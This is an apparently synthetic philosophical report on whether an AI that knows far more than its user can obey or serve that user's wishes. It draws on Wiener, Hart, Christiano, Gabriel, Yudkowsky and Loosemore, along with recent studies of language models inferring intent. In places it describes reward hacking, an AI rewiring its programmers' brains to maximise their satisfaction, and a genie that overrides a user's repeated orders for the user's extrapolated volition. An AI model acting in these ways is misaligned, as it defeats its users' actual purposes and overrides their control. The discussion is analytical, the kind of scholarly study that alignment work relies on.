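# Can a machine that knows far more than its user obey that user, and what would it mean for it to try?

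## The two questions and the ideas they need

This report asks two questions that draw on both engineering and philosophy. Can a machine that knows far more than its user obey that user? And what would it mean for such a machine to try to do what the user wants, if it may not know what that is? The user is the person whose orders and wishes the machine has to follow. An order is whatever the user tells the machine to do, in words or by a signal. A wish is whatever the user wants, whether or not they have expressed it in an order.

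Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised the worry behind the question about obeying before most of the technology existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a slaveholder, who wants his slave to be intelligent, and therefore useful, and also subservient. But "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote. His example was a learned Greek slave with a less intelligent Roman master. The slave must often have run his master's affairs when he was supposed to be obeying his wishes.

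Wiener's "must have" is a guess about Rome, and he offers no evidence for it. The Greek slave in his example both knows more than his master and has interests of his own that conflict with his master's wishes. It isn't obvious which of these undermines his obedience. A slave who cared only about his master's wishes might still end up running the household because he decides what the master gets to hear, but that would need a separate argument.

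A few paragraphs later in the same article, Wiener raises nearly the opposite fear, using stories in which magic grants wishes too literally. In "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. The danger here is too little knowledge, since the factory has no information about what its owner cares about beyond the one quantity in its program. Wiener therefore advises that, with machines too fast to interrupt, we be quite sure that the purpose we put in "is the purpose which we really desire".

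Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that any "intentions" it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that the checkers program was beating Samuel consistently. Samuel attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed, and still held that it had no will. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as a brain that acted independently of people, but thought it about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

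If Samuel was right, the question about obeying loses much of its point, because a machine without a will can't want something different from its user. But his reply doesn't solve the problem of the bottle factory, whose owner went bankrupt even though every instruction came from a person.

### What there is to know

The two questions seem to concern different machines. It is easy to imagine a machine that knows everything when asking about obeying, but asking about trying presupposes that the machine does not know what its user wants. A machine that knew everything would know that too, so it would either do what the user wanted or not, and it is hard to see what would be left for it to try.

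The trouble comes from treating "everything" as a single category. Suppose a woman orders a machine to sell her late father's house for a good price. Some facts about the world bear on the sale, such as what similar houses fetch, how far damp has spread in the cellar, and which bidder plans to demolish the house. Other facts concern what she wants now. She would like the sale finished by spring and would rather not sell to a developer, although she hasn't mentioned either. Then a charity offers two thirds of the market price to turn the house into a hospice named after her father. She has never considered anything like this. What she would want if she did consider it is separate from both the facts about the world and what she wants now.

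A machine can know far more than its user about the housing market and still not know how she feels about developers. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to), draws this distinction in passing in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where he lists ways a well-meaning assistant may still go wrong. The assistant may not know enough about the world to notice that an action has some side effect. It may also foresee the side effect but not realise that it is bad, because it doesn't know what its employer cares about, and more market data would not fix that.

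The hospice offer is harder than either. There may be a definite answer to what she would want, and a machine that understood her well enough could work it out. But her answer may also depend on how the machine put the matter to her, including what it mentioned first and whether it raised the offer the week after the funeral or the month after. In that case there may be no single fact for the machine to know.

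This is why both questions can apply to one machine. An all-knowing machine would know every relevant fact, including every fact about its user's wishes. It could know everything about the woman and her father's house, and it could still be unclear what trying to serve her would mean when the charity calls, because the facts might not settle that. The two questions overlap more plainly for a machine that is not all-knowing, because it can know vastly more than its user about almost everything and still be unsure what she wants this afternoon.

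### Obeying and conforming

In ordinary talk, anyone who does what you told them to do has obeyed you. Writers on authority usually require more. Knowles, in *The Domain of Authority*, quotes the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who holds that someone obeys you only if they do what you told them to do because you told them to.

Conforming to an order means doing what it asks, for whatever reason, while obeying it means doing so because of the order. Suppose a doctor orders ten milligrams of a drug for a patient. One nurse gives it because the doctor ordered it. Another has already read the chart and concluded that the patient needs ten milligrams, and would have given it without the order. Both nurses conform to the order, but only the first obeys it. The dose and the chart entry are the same in both cases, so only a different order would tell the nurses apart. If the doctor had ordered five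 milligrams, the first nurse would have given five, and the second would have given ten or at least called the doctor to argue.

In his 1982 essay "Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons" (published in Spanish in 1997 as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined what someone like the obedient nurse responds to in an order. He started from Thomas Hobbes's remark that a person who commands says "do this" and expects no reason beyond his own will, and he drew two features of commands from it.

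One feature of an order is that it is peremptory, meaning that the person who gives it wants it to replace the hearer's own weighing of pros and cons. If the order were just another pro, even the heaviest, the hearer would still be deciding for himself. The other feature is that an order is a content-independent reason, meaning that it counts because someone gave it, whatever it says. In an extract reprinted in *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?* (Gur, 2011), Hart writes that the actions a commander orders "may have nothing in common", yet the commander intends each order to be a reason for acting. An ordinary reason, by contrast, depends on the action it supports. If you shut the window because you are cold, your reason depends on what shutting the window does, and it would be no reason to open one. But in Joseph Raz's example, someone with authority over you may order you to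 leave the room or to stay in it, and either order gives you a reason to do as it says.

Hart notes that people may accept someone's orders only within certain fields of conduct. The obedient nurse, for example, would presumably refuse to give a fatal dose. He also writes that most people under a ruler may merely conform, in the sense used here, doing what the orders say only because the orders mostly match what prudence or morality already inclined them to do.

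Nothing in Hart's account appears to rule out an all-knowing machine that treats its user's orders as peremptory. Such a machine can hardly avoid knowing the merits of whatever it is ordered to do, so the order has no weighing-up left to forestall. This seems less serious a problem when we compare the machine to a civil servant, who may know that a policy is a poor one but not let that settle what she does, and carry it out because the minister decided on it.

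Many nurses give a drug because a doctor's order is good evidence that the patient needs it, and a reliable enough lab report would do as well. An all-knowing machine can't obey for this reason, because it learns nothing from an order. If it obeys, it must do so in the way Hart describes, by giving the order weight beyond the information it provides. Otherwise it is in the position of the nurse who had read the chart, and the user's orders make no difference to what it does.

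Gur takes seriously the doubt that anyone's bare say-so can be a reason, since people do not seem able to create reasons just by demanding things. He distinguishes between describing what people treat as a reason when they deliberate, which plainly includes an authority's say-so in practices such as law, and claiming that the say-so is a good reason. Gur thinks it needs support from something else to be a good reason. The lawmaker may be better placed to judge than the people who have to comply, or the procedure may have been fair. Everyone may also need to coordinate, as when a rule has us all drive on the right, even though a rule to drive on the left would have worked equally well.

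The question of whether a machine can obey needs only the descriptive claim. The machine has to treat the order as a reason, and it can do that whether or not the order deserves it. Whether it should is a separate and pressing question, because the first kind of backing requires the person giving the order to be the better judge, and a user who knows far less than the machine often won't be.

Hart also discusses some odd cases that help distinguish orders from wishes. A sadistic sergeant-major keeps giving a muddled recruit orders, hoping he will get one wrong so that the sergeant can punish him. God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son, to test his obedience, but does not want the sacrifice to happen. Hart doubts whether we should call these orders at all, and treats them as dependent on sincere orders. But suppose the recruit were an all-knowing machine. It could do what the sergeant ordered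 or what he wanted, which was for it to fail, but not both. Knowing more about the sergeant would only make this conflict plainer, whereas a recruit who knew less would obey without noticing it.

### Aiming at whatever the user wants

While Hart writes about orders, Christiano defines alignment in terms of wishes. He proposes that an AI is aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". People now usually call this condition intent alignment, to distinguish it from more demanding ones.

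The phrase "trying to do what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call de dicto and de re. On the de dicto reading, the agent aims to do whatever H wants and thinks of its aim in those terms. On the de re reading, the agent aims at the particular thing H in fact wants, whether or not it thinks of that thing as what H wants. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who goes to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what H wants de dicto but not de re. Christiano intends his definition de dicto, so he counts the assistant as aligned.

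In the reverse case, an assistant brings home oranges because he likes the colour, without having thought about H. He was aiming at the very thing H wanted, so the de re reading is true of him and the de dicto reading is false. H gets the right fruit this time, but may not if H's wants change.

An all-knowing machine that aimed at whatever H wants would never buy apples by mistake. It would buy oranges, and so would a machine that aimed at oranges. Someone watching them shop could not tell the two apart until H's taste changed. If H came to want pears, the machine with the de dicto aim would switch to pears, and the other would keep buying oranges. This is the same test as changing the doctor's order, applied to a wish.

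Christiano defines alignment by the assistant's motives, and explicitly not by its knowledge or ability. An assistant that knew everything about H would make fewer mistakes about what H wants, which would make it better but no more aligned. An aligned AI may misread an instruction, make moral or psychological errors, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano makes an exception for systems too limited to recognise H or communicate with H, because it may make no sense to ask whether they are aligned. He chose a narrow definition because wider ones include problems that he thinks are much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques, although he grants that a wider definition, or the de re reading, would be defensible.

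Under Christiano's definition, a machine can know any amount and still be wholly devoted to doing what its user wants, whereas Wiener thought that machines become less subservient as they become more intelligent. The definition shows that the idea of a devoted machine that knows everything is coherent, which is more than Wiener allowed. But it can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, that its devotion would last as its knowledge grew, or that its user would be in charge of anything.

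The definition also rests on two expressions that Christiano considers unclear. One is "trying", along with the related words "intention", "incentive" and "motive". Christiano thinks it is probably a mistake to say that a machine-learning system is trying to achieve whatever objective its training optimised it for. He argues that evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise it.

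The other expression is "what H wants", which he calls "even more problematic". He says nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants until someone clarifies the expression. The example of apples and oranges makes this look too easy. H has a settled taste in fruit, and an unsure assistant could ask about it after weighing how much the choice matters to H against how annoying the question would be. But the woman with the house to sell has no settled view about hospices, and asking her might give her one.

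## From the words of an order to what the user wants

People who give orders usually want more than they say, and it isn't obvious what a machine should follow when an order doesn't cover a case. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind defines six candidates, which he argues differ in important ways: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. But *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found researchers still using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for whatever an AI should be aligned with.

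### One order and six things to follow

Suppose a landlord tells a machine, "Get my inbox to zero by tonight." The inbox has nine hundred messages, mostly newsletters. But a plumber has sent a bill, a former tenant wants her deposit back, the landlord's sister has written three times without an answer, and he hasn't opened a letter from the hospital.

If the machine follows his instructions, it can delete all nine hundred messages in a second. Gabriel warns against this kind of literalism with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He also describes an AI system that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going in circles to collect points, without ever finishing the race.

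A machine that follows the landlord's expressed intentions does what he means by the order. It cancels the newsletters, pays the plumber and drafts some replies. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to try to close the gap between instructions and intentions, but he doesn't think that is enough. To grasp an intention, a machine may need to know a lot about the person's preferences and the culture that gives the words their meaning. Intentions can also be mistaken or harmful, and sometimes there is no intention to follow. The landlord can't have formed one about what the hospital wants, because he hasn't read the letter.

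His revealed preferences are the ones his behaviour shows. He has announced every January that he will clear his inbox, and has never done it. He opens offers on power tools within minutes and leaves his sister's messages unread. A machine that followed this record might leave the inbox full and put the power tool offers at the top. But he might be ignoring his sister's messages because he doesn't want to hear from her, or because he is waiting until he has time to write to her properly. Gabriel calls this problem "degeneracy", a term he takes from the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. It means that many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour the best choice. Behaviour also reveals little about what he would want in situations that rarely come up, such as emergencies. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers still rely heavily on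 preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, although a consensus is emerging that this isn't enough.

The landlord's informed preferences are what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts. The letter asks him to ring by five o'clock to arrange a scan. If he knew that, he would want the machine to interrupt him at once and leave the newsletters until tomorrow.

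Now imagine that the landlord dreads hospitals so much that he would skip the scan even if he fully understood the risk. Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that someone can be fully informed and reason well and still want things that harm them. A machine that followed the landlord's informed preferences would let him skip the scan, while one that followed his interests, meaning what is objectively best for him, would book it.

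Finally, a machine that follows values does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". The landlord owes his tenant the deposit, but she is unlikely to sue, so keeping it may well be in his interest. Gabriel uses theft to show that an act can benefit a person who has no right to do it. The machine would presumably return the money. But if the landlord sincerely believes that tenants who scuff the walls forfeit their deposits, his morality and society's conflict. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's account of values as too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. That might help a machine find out what the landlord values, but not whether it should follow his values or society's.

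Gabriel favours principles that combine several candidates, so that a person directs the machine within limits that protect others. Only some of his candidates concern what the user orders or wants, and that difference matters for obedience. Instructions are orders, while intentions, revealed preferences and informed preferences are different accounts of what the user wants. Interests and values can require things that the user neither ordered nor wants on any of these accounts. If a man would refuse the scan even when fully informed, a machine that books it for him may be doing him good, but it isn't obeying him or conforming to his wishes.

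An all-knowing machine would know what each candidate required of it that evening, but it couldn't work out from those facts which candidate to follow.

### Why a longer order doesn't help

The landlord might try to close the gap himself by adding conditions, such as "don't delete anything I'll need". The best-known argument that this won't work is in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. His argument concerns an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump.

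The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Its user can also make some outcomes more likely than others by giving each a probability of reset. The chance of ending up with an outcome is then proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that it doesn't trigger a reset. If a fair coin has a 99% chance of a reset on heads and 1% on tails, heads has a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and tails 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The pump has no mind. It produces whatever outcome its user specifies, by any route that physics allows and that isn't too improbable for the device to survive.

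In Yudkowsky's story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in for her because you are in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't accept English, but it has a scanner, so you hold up a photograph of her head and shoulders and have the software pick out the body attached to them. Then you set the probability of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building, and press Enter. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air and far from the centre of the building, which meets the condition you set.

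The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which you press it is almost certain to be reset. This is supposed to guarantee that you are happy with the result, but it doesn't work in futures where you can't reach the button, for example because a burning beam falls on you as you start to move your hand.

You could patch the request by ruling out futures in which the building's materials scatter too widely, but your mother might then fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky argues that adding more patches of this kind won't help. You reject the explosion because you foresee that your mother would die and you don't want her to, not because you already had a rule against blowing up a building with her inside. To replace that judgement with a list of forbidden events, you would have to record your verdict on every way things could go.

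Asking for her to come out alive and well would be better, but it leaves out everything else you care about. Yudkowsky asks whether you would accept the death of the family dog or a convicted murderer to save her, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it would matter if she had only eighteen months to live. You may well have answers, but you wouldn't think to put them in the order.

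Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that a brain is finite, so some finite description would cover all the judgements its owner would make. A finite order could therefore state everything that matters in principle, but he claims the description would be enormous, too long for a person to give as an order in practice.

How far this applies to a real machine depends on how many ways it can find and use to reach the goal. People give each other short orders all the time, and a neighbour you asked to rescue your mother would think of stairs and ladders, not explosives. A machine limited to the sorts of things firefighters do would need far less information about your values than the pump would. Yudkowsky allows for this by exempting genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". The difficulty grows with the machine's abilities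 and is worst when the machine can find plans its user would never have thought to forbid.

He thinks a powerful genie is safe only if it shares all the standards by which you judge outcomes, and in that case you needn't wish for anything, because it would already do what you should have wished for. On Hart's account of orders, such a genie isn't obeying you. It is like the nurse who had read the chart and would have given the ten milligrams without the doctor's order. The comparison fits best if the genie also knows everything, because a machine that shared the landlord's values but didn't know he wanted a clear inbox by tonight would still need him to tell it.

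### Knowing what was meant and acting on it

The Outcome Pump doesn't understand anything, but a machine that understood the request might not have sent for a ladder either. In a note added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. He says it makes no such prediction, and that the essay concerns how much we would have to get a machine to want.

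The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thinks understanding plays a larger role than Yudkowsky allows. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he discusses an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which an all-powerful computer whose goal is to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The programmers protest that this isn't what they meant, but the machine carries on. Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine couldn't behave like this.

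Loosemore argues that such a machine would know it can reach bad conclusions, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities are subject to error, and it often has to cut its reasoning short. The programmers' protest is overwhelming evidence that the dopamine plan is one of those bad conclusions. To go ahead, the machine would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, a rule that Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He doubts that any coherent, intelligent system could follow this rule while knowing that its conclusions can be wrong. He adds that a machine that could ignore so large a contradiction would surely have ignored others while it was learning, and would never have become superintelligent.

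Loosemore also proposes adding code that steps in whenever the machine's plans diverge from what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered a similar check and called it an extremely good idea, but objected that a machine that aimed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replies that a machine that has to check before it acts would have to check before doing that, too. He says Yudkowsky gets his result only by assuming that the machine puts efficiency above everything else, and that a designer could easily give it different priorities.

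One reader replied in the comments under Loosemore's essay that programmers might try to write "benevolence" into the machine and end up with a formula, B001, that doesn't quite capture it. The machine would then use all its intelligence to maximise B001. It may realise that the programmers meant something else, B002, but the reader asked why a machine with the goal of maximising B001 would switch. People often sum up this reply as "the genie knows but doesn't care".

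Loosemore complained that the reader was repeating a position his essay had already refuted. But his essay doesn't really answer the objection, because it treats the dopamine plan as an error in reasoning. If the machine believed that the programmers meant the drip, their protest would show that it was wrong, and it could hardly keep believing it. The machine in the reader's comment has no false belief to correct. It already believes they meant B002, but doing what they meant isn't its goal. Similarly, a tax adviser may know exactly what the legislature was trying to achieve and use the loophole anyway, and we don't think she is any less intelligent for it.

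Another reader asked whether a machine driven to seek the truth might come to care about real benevolence. It would certainly learn what benevolence is, but knowing that isn't enough to make it benevolent.

Loosemore's argument works for a machine that has the right aim. If it aims at whatever its user wants, in Christiano's de dicto sense, it can't coherently act on a reading it knows is wrong. But its intelligence doesn't give it that aim, so its builders have to. In Loosemore and Yudkowsky's debate, the builders had to write a goal into the machine before it was clever enough to understand what they meant. A line of code meant to say "do what we intend" would have been open to the same mistakes as B001.

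Language models change this part of the dispute because nobody writes a goal into them by hand. Developers first train them on an enormous amount of human writing, and only then train them to follow requests. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that today's systems therefore have to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. When developers start rewarding helpful answers, the model already has some idea of what helpfulness is, whereas the programmers in the older debate had to define it from scratch. This removes a large part of the difficulty, but, as the same essay acknowledges, it doesn't guarantee that the model ends up motivated by the concept. Training might instead teach it to aim at something that usually goes along with helpfulness, such as pleasing the people who rate its answers.

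### How well language models recover intent

How much current models understand of what their users want is something researchers can test. One approach is to see whether a model's answers change when the user's purpose changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, split the variation in a model's answers into three parts. If v is the answer, I the intent and p the particular wording, then:

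Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

The first term measures how much the average answer changes when the intent changes, and the second measures how much it changes between wordings of the same intent. The third measures how much the answers vary when the model gets the same wording repeatedly. Kunievsky and Evans divide each term by the total, so the three shares add up to one. A model that understands its users should have a large first share and a small second one.

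The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 24 questions requiring a numerical estimate, on subjects such as transport and personal finance. Each question had 12 versions with different details, and each version counted as a different intent. They made ten paraphrases by translating the questions through a series of languages and back into English. Five open models, three from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family, produced about 1.77 million answers in total.

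Changes of intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, and a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did almost as well overall as a Llama model with 70 billion. Even a model that understood the question perfectly would score below 100%, because estimates like these should still vary somewhat.

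Kunievsky and Evans define "intent" narrowly. Two prompts share an intent if they call for the same distribution of answers, so a question about a coin toss can have the same intent as one about whether a random number is positive. Their test also measures consistency, not correctness, so a model that misunderstood every version of a question in the same way could score well. It would be a good test of whether the landlord gets the same result from "clear my inbox" as from "get my inbox to zero", but not of whether he wanted that result.

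Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) come closer to the landlord's problem in *Implicit Intelligence*. They put 16 models in charge of simulated phones and computers and gave them simple requests with unstated requirements that the models could discover by looking around. One request was to delete old documents to free up space, but the user obviously wouldn't want to lose active projects or files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. But Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model had failed it and at least one had passed, and they had revised many scenarios to make a model fail, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

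A model that is missing a requirement could also ask for it. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), researchers gave four families of open models a person's plan and only some of their goals, and none of the models asked a question. This is weak evidence that models don't ask, because the prompts told them to name all the goals in a single reply.

People also ask for the wrong thing because they have misunderstood their own problem. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collects 8,115 such requests, most synthetic and some from online forums. In one, someone whose icing keeps sliding off their cupcakes asks what to add to thicken it. The cupcakes are still warm, so they need to cool. Yerukola and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used another model to judge whether each answer dealt with the stated request, the underlying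 problem or both.

On 102 everyday requests collected by hand, the models answered the stated request 82–86% of the time and offered a solution to the underlying problem 48–63% of the time. People answered the stated request 46% of the time and offered a solution to the underlying problem 95% of the time. On the programming site Stack Overflow, the gap between models and people was much smaller, and GPT-5 offered a solution to the underlying problem slightly more often than people did (71% against 67%). However, the models recognised the misunderstanding there only 47–60% of the time, against about 80% for people.

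The comparison favours the humans, because Yerukola and colleagues used the human answers to infer what the asker really needed, and nobody checked with the askers. Which side did better is also a matter of opinion. The human experts often ignored what the person had asked for, while the models usually provided it, so the models did better if a machine should follow instructions.

The models were better at recognising an answer that met the user's need than at producing one, and this gap bears most on the dispute between Loosemore and Yudkowsky. When Yerukola and colleagues showed them a literal answer and one that addressed the underlying problem, they chose the second 56–84% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the request. They produced such answers much less often on their own. Even when the researchers told them what the person wanted, most models still fell short of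 the human answers.

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, looked for the same gap inside six small open models. Kwon wrote pairs of messages that ended identically ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now.") but began differently, so that the sender wanted recognition in one and criticism in the other. In all six models, a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly from the model's internal activity just before it replied. Three of the models still gave unwanted feedback to more than a third of the senders who wanted recognition. When Kwon adjusted the internal activity of those three along a direction related to the sender's intent, they respected that intent 85–98% of the time.

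These results show that a system can carry information about what someone meant and still not act on it. They don't yet show a genie that knows what its user meant and doesn't care. A classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model knows it in Loosemore's sense. In the model that Kwon studied most closely, a plain instruction improved the replies about as much as the internal adjustment did. This looks more like a habit of offering feedback than a rival goal, since a machine bent on maximising B001 wouldn't change course because someone asked it to.

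## Wishes about things the user cannot conceive

A machine that knows far more than its user may find options that the user couldn't understand however patiently it explained them. It isn't obvious that people have wishes about such options at all. The landlord, by contrast, would have understood the letter from the hospital if he had read it. The woman selling her father's house had never thought about hospices, but she could do so as well as anyone once the charity rang.

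Nobody can give a direct example of something people cannot conceive, because describing it would require conceiving it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer therefore uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025). He supposes that ants had aligned humans with their interests, and writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants under different arrangements. By alignment he means that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than looking after the ants as humans see fit. He sets aside how ants could achieve this and whether it would be fair to the humans, and asks only whether the ants would be well served if it worked.

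### Humans who work for ants

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants' colony and spear any anteater that comes near. The ants get reliable help with everything they know they need. Then many of the ants start dying, and the humans, who have never studied disease, don't know what to do or whether they should respond.

The humans in the second memoir can act however they like, and they are driven by the satisfaction of killing anteaters. So they farm anteaters, drop them beside the colonies and spear them, and are genuinely sad when one eats a lot of ants first. AI researchers call this reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In most such stories the reader can see the disaster coming, but Conitzer points out that the ants couldn't have foreseen anteater farms, and that nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

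Several of the other arrangements would prevent the farms by limiting what humans may do with their knowledge. In the third memoir, humans may study the world in their spare time, but the help they give stays the same. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies but do nothing about it, and most of the ants die. In the fourth, they may only inform the ants, much as some researchers propose building AI that answers questions and never acts. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, though a warning doesn't always save an ant, but they can't explain infection. In the fifth, they may act on their theories, but only in ways the ants could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

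The sixth arrangement makes certain things sacred. The humans may not alter the ant hill or the rest of the ants' surroundings, but may do anything else. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, begin to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the Earth as the sun ages. No other arrangement protects the ants so well. But the ants can never leave Earth, even if they would have accepted a slightly different ant hill in order to do so. Conitzer also doubts that anyone could cleanly separate what may be changed from what may not, and he is uneasy about using a whole universe to serve one species on one planet.

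In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans do. The narrator's job is to help accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so they live to see other colonies develop rapidly. The Council thinks the ants would probably want this, though its members disagreed. It stopped consulting the ants about such things long ago. Nothing is off limits any more, but the ants no longer have any real say. Conitzer isn't sure there is a fact about what they would want here, because ants that could understand the choice would have to be different from actual ants.

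The fungus and the spaceship raise different problems. If the ants have wishes at all, they almost certainly wish to survive the fungus, but they can't conceive of the remedy. A patient's wish to get well covers a drug whose chemistry he will never understand, and the ants' wish to survive could cover an antifungal in the same way. The fungus stories therefore count against limiting a machine to means its user can recognise, but not against having it follow the user. With the spaceship, the ants can't conceive of the outcome itself, so it is much harder to say what following them would mean.

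### Asking what the user would want with more information

The Council is trying to follow informed preferences, which were among Gabriel's six candidates. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) illustrates the appeal with a thirsty man who wants to drink what is in a glass, but would stop wanting to if he learned it was poison.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a careful version of the idea. He takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his situation. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself, since A+, for instance, already has all the information and has no use for more.

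Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick and, without knowing it, dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids, but if he were in Lonnie's place, he would still want to want them. Railton adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because of Lonnie-Plus's opinion. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would have that opinion.

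Railton offers this as a theory of what is good for a person, not as a theory of obedience. If Lonnie tells a machine to bring him milk and it brings water, it has disobeyed him. It may still have conformed to his wish, because he wanted the milk partly to settle his stomach. But suppose he knew about dehydration and wanted milk anyway, because it reminded him of home. Water might still rank first under the theory, and then the machine would have to explain why Lonnie-Plus's wishes count as Lonnie's.

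### Extrapolating a wish

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed something similar as the goal for a superintelligent AI. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A helper that knows where the diamond is could tell Fred or hand him box B. It could also quietly move the diamond into box A, which would satisfy both his order and his wish.

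The extrapolation gets harder as the new Fred moves further from the old one. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like. He would need years of education first. He might come out of it as any of several people who would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise them. Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong:

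- Spread is the extent to which nobody can predict what the person would want, because the answer is random or too hard to compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, and at a long distance he would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

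Yudkowsky would have the AI extrapolate a wish by adding facts and by asking what people would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

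The "coherent" in the title refers to agreement between people. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act where they converge. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The proposal is an awkward model of following a user because it has no single user, and the AI could extrapolate one person's wish perfectly and then act against it. Yudkowsky also meant it only as a starting point for working out what people wanted to replace it with, and he wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

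What carries over to a single user is his caution about distant wishes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we could grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes there are. An AI should need much better evidence to do something on behalf of a distant self than to hold back on its behalf. (He says later in the paper that he had already come to doubt whether his detailed rules about this belonged in the starting design.)

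Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. But he sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him of a fatal wish, then grants it when he insists. The genie Yudkowsky has in mind would therefore disobey a clear, repeated order for the sake of what Fred would want. It might well serve Fred better than an obedient genie would, but nothing Fred said would be final unless the genie agreed that it expressed his volition.

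### Whether the informed user can speak for the actual one

Philosophers were arguing about informed preferences long before anyone suggested giving them to an AI. Richard Brandt, for example, defined a good thing as one a person would still desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the patient repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the available information that could affect his desires.

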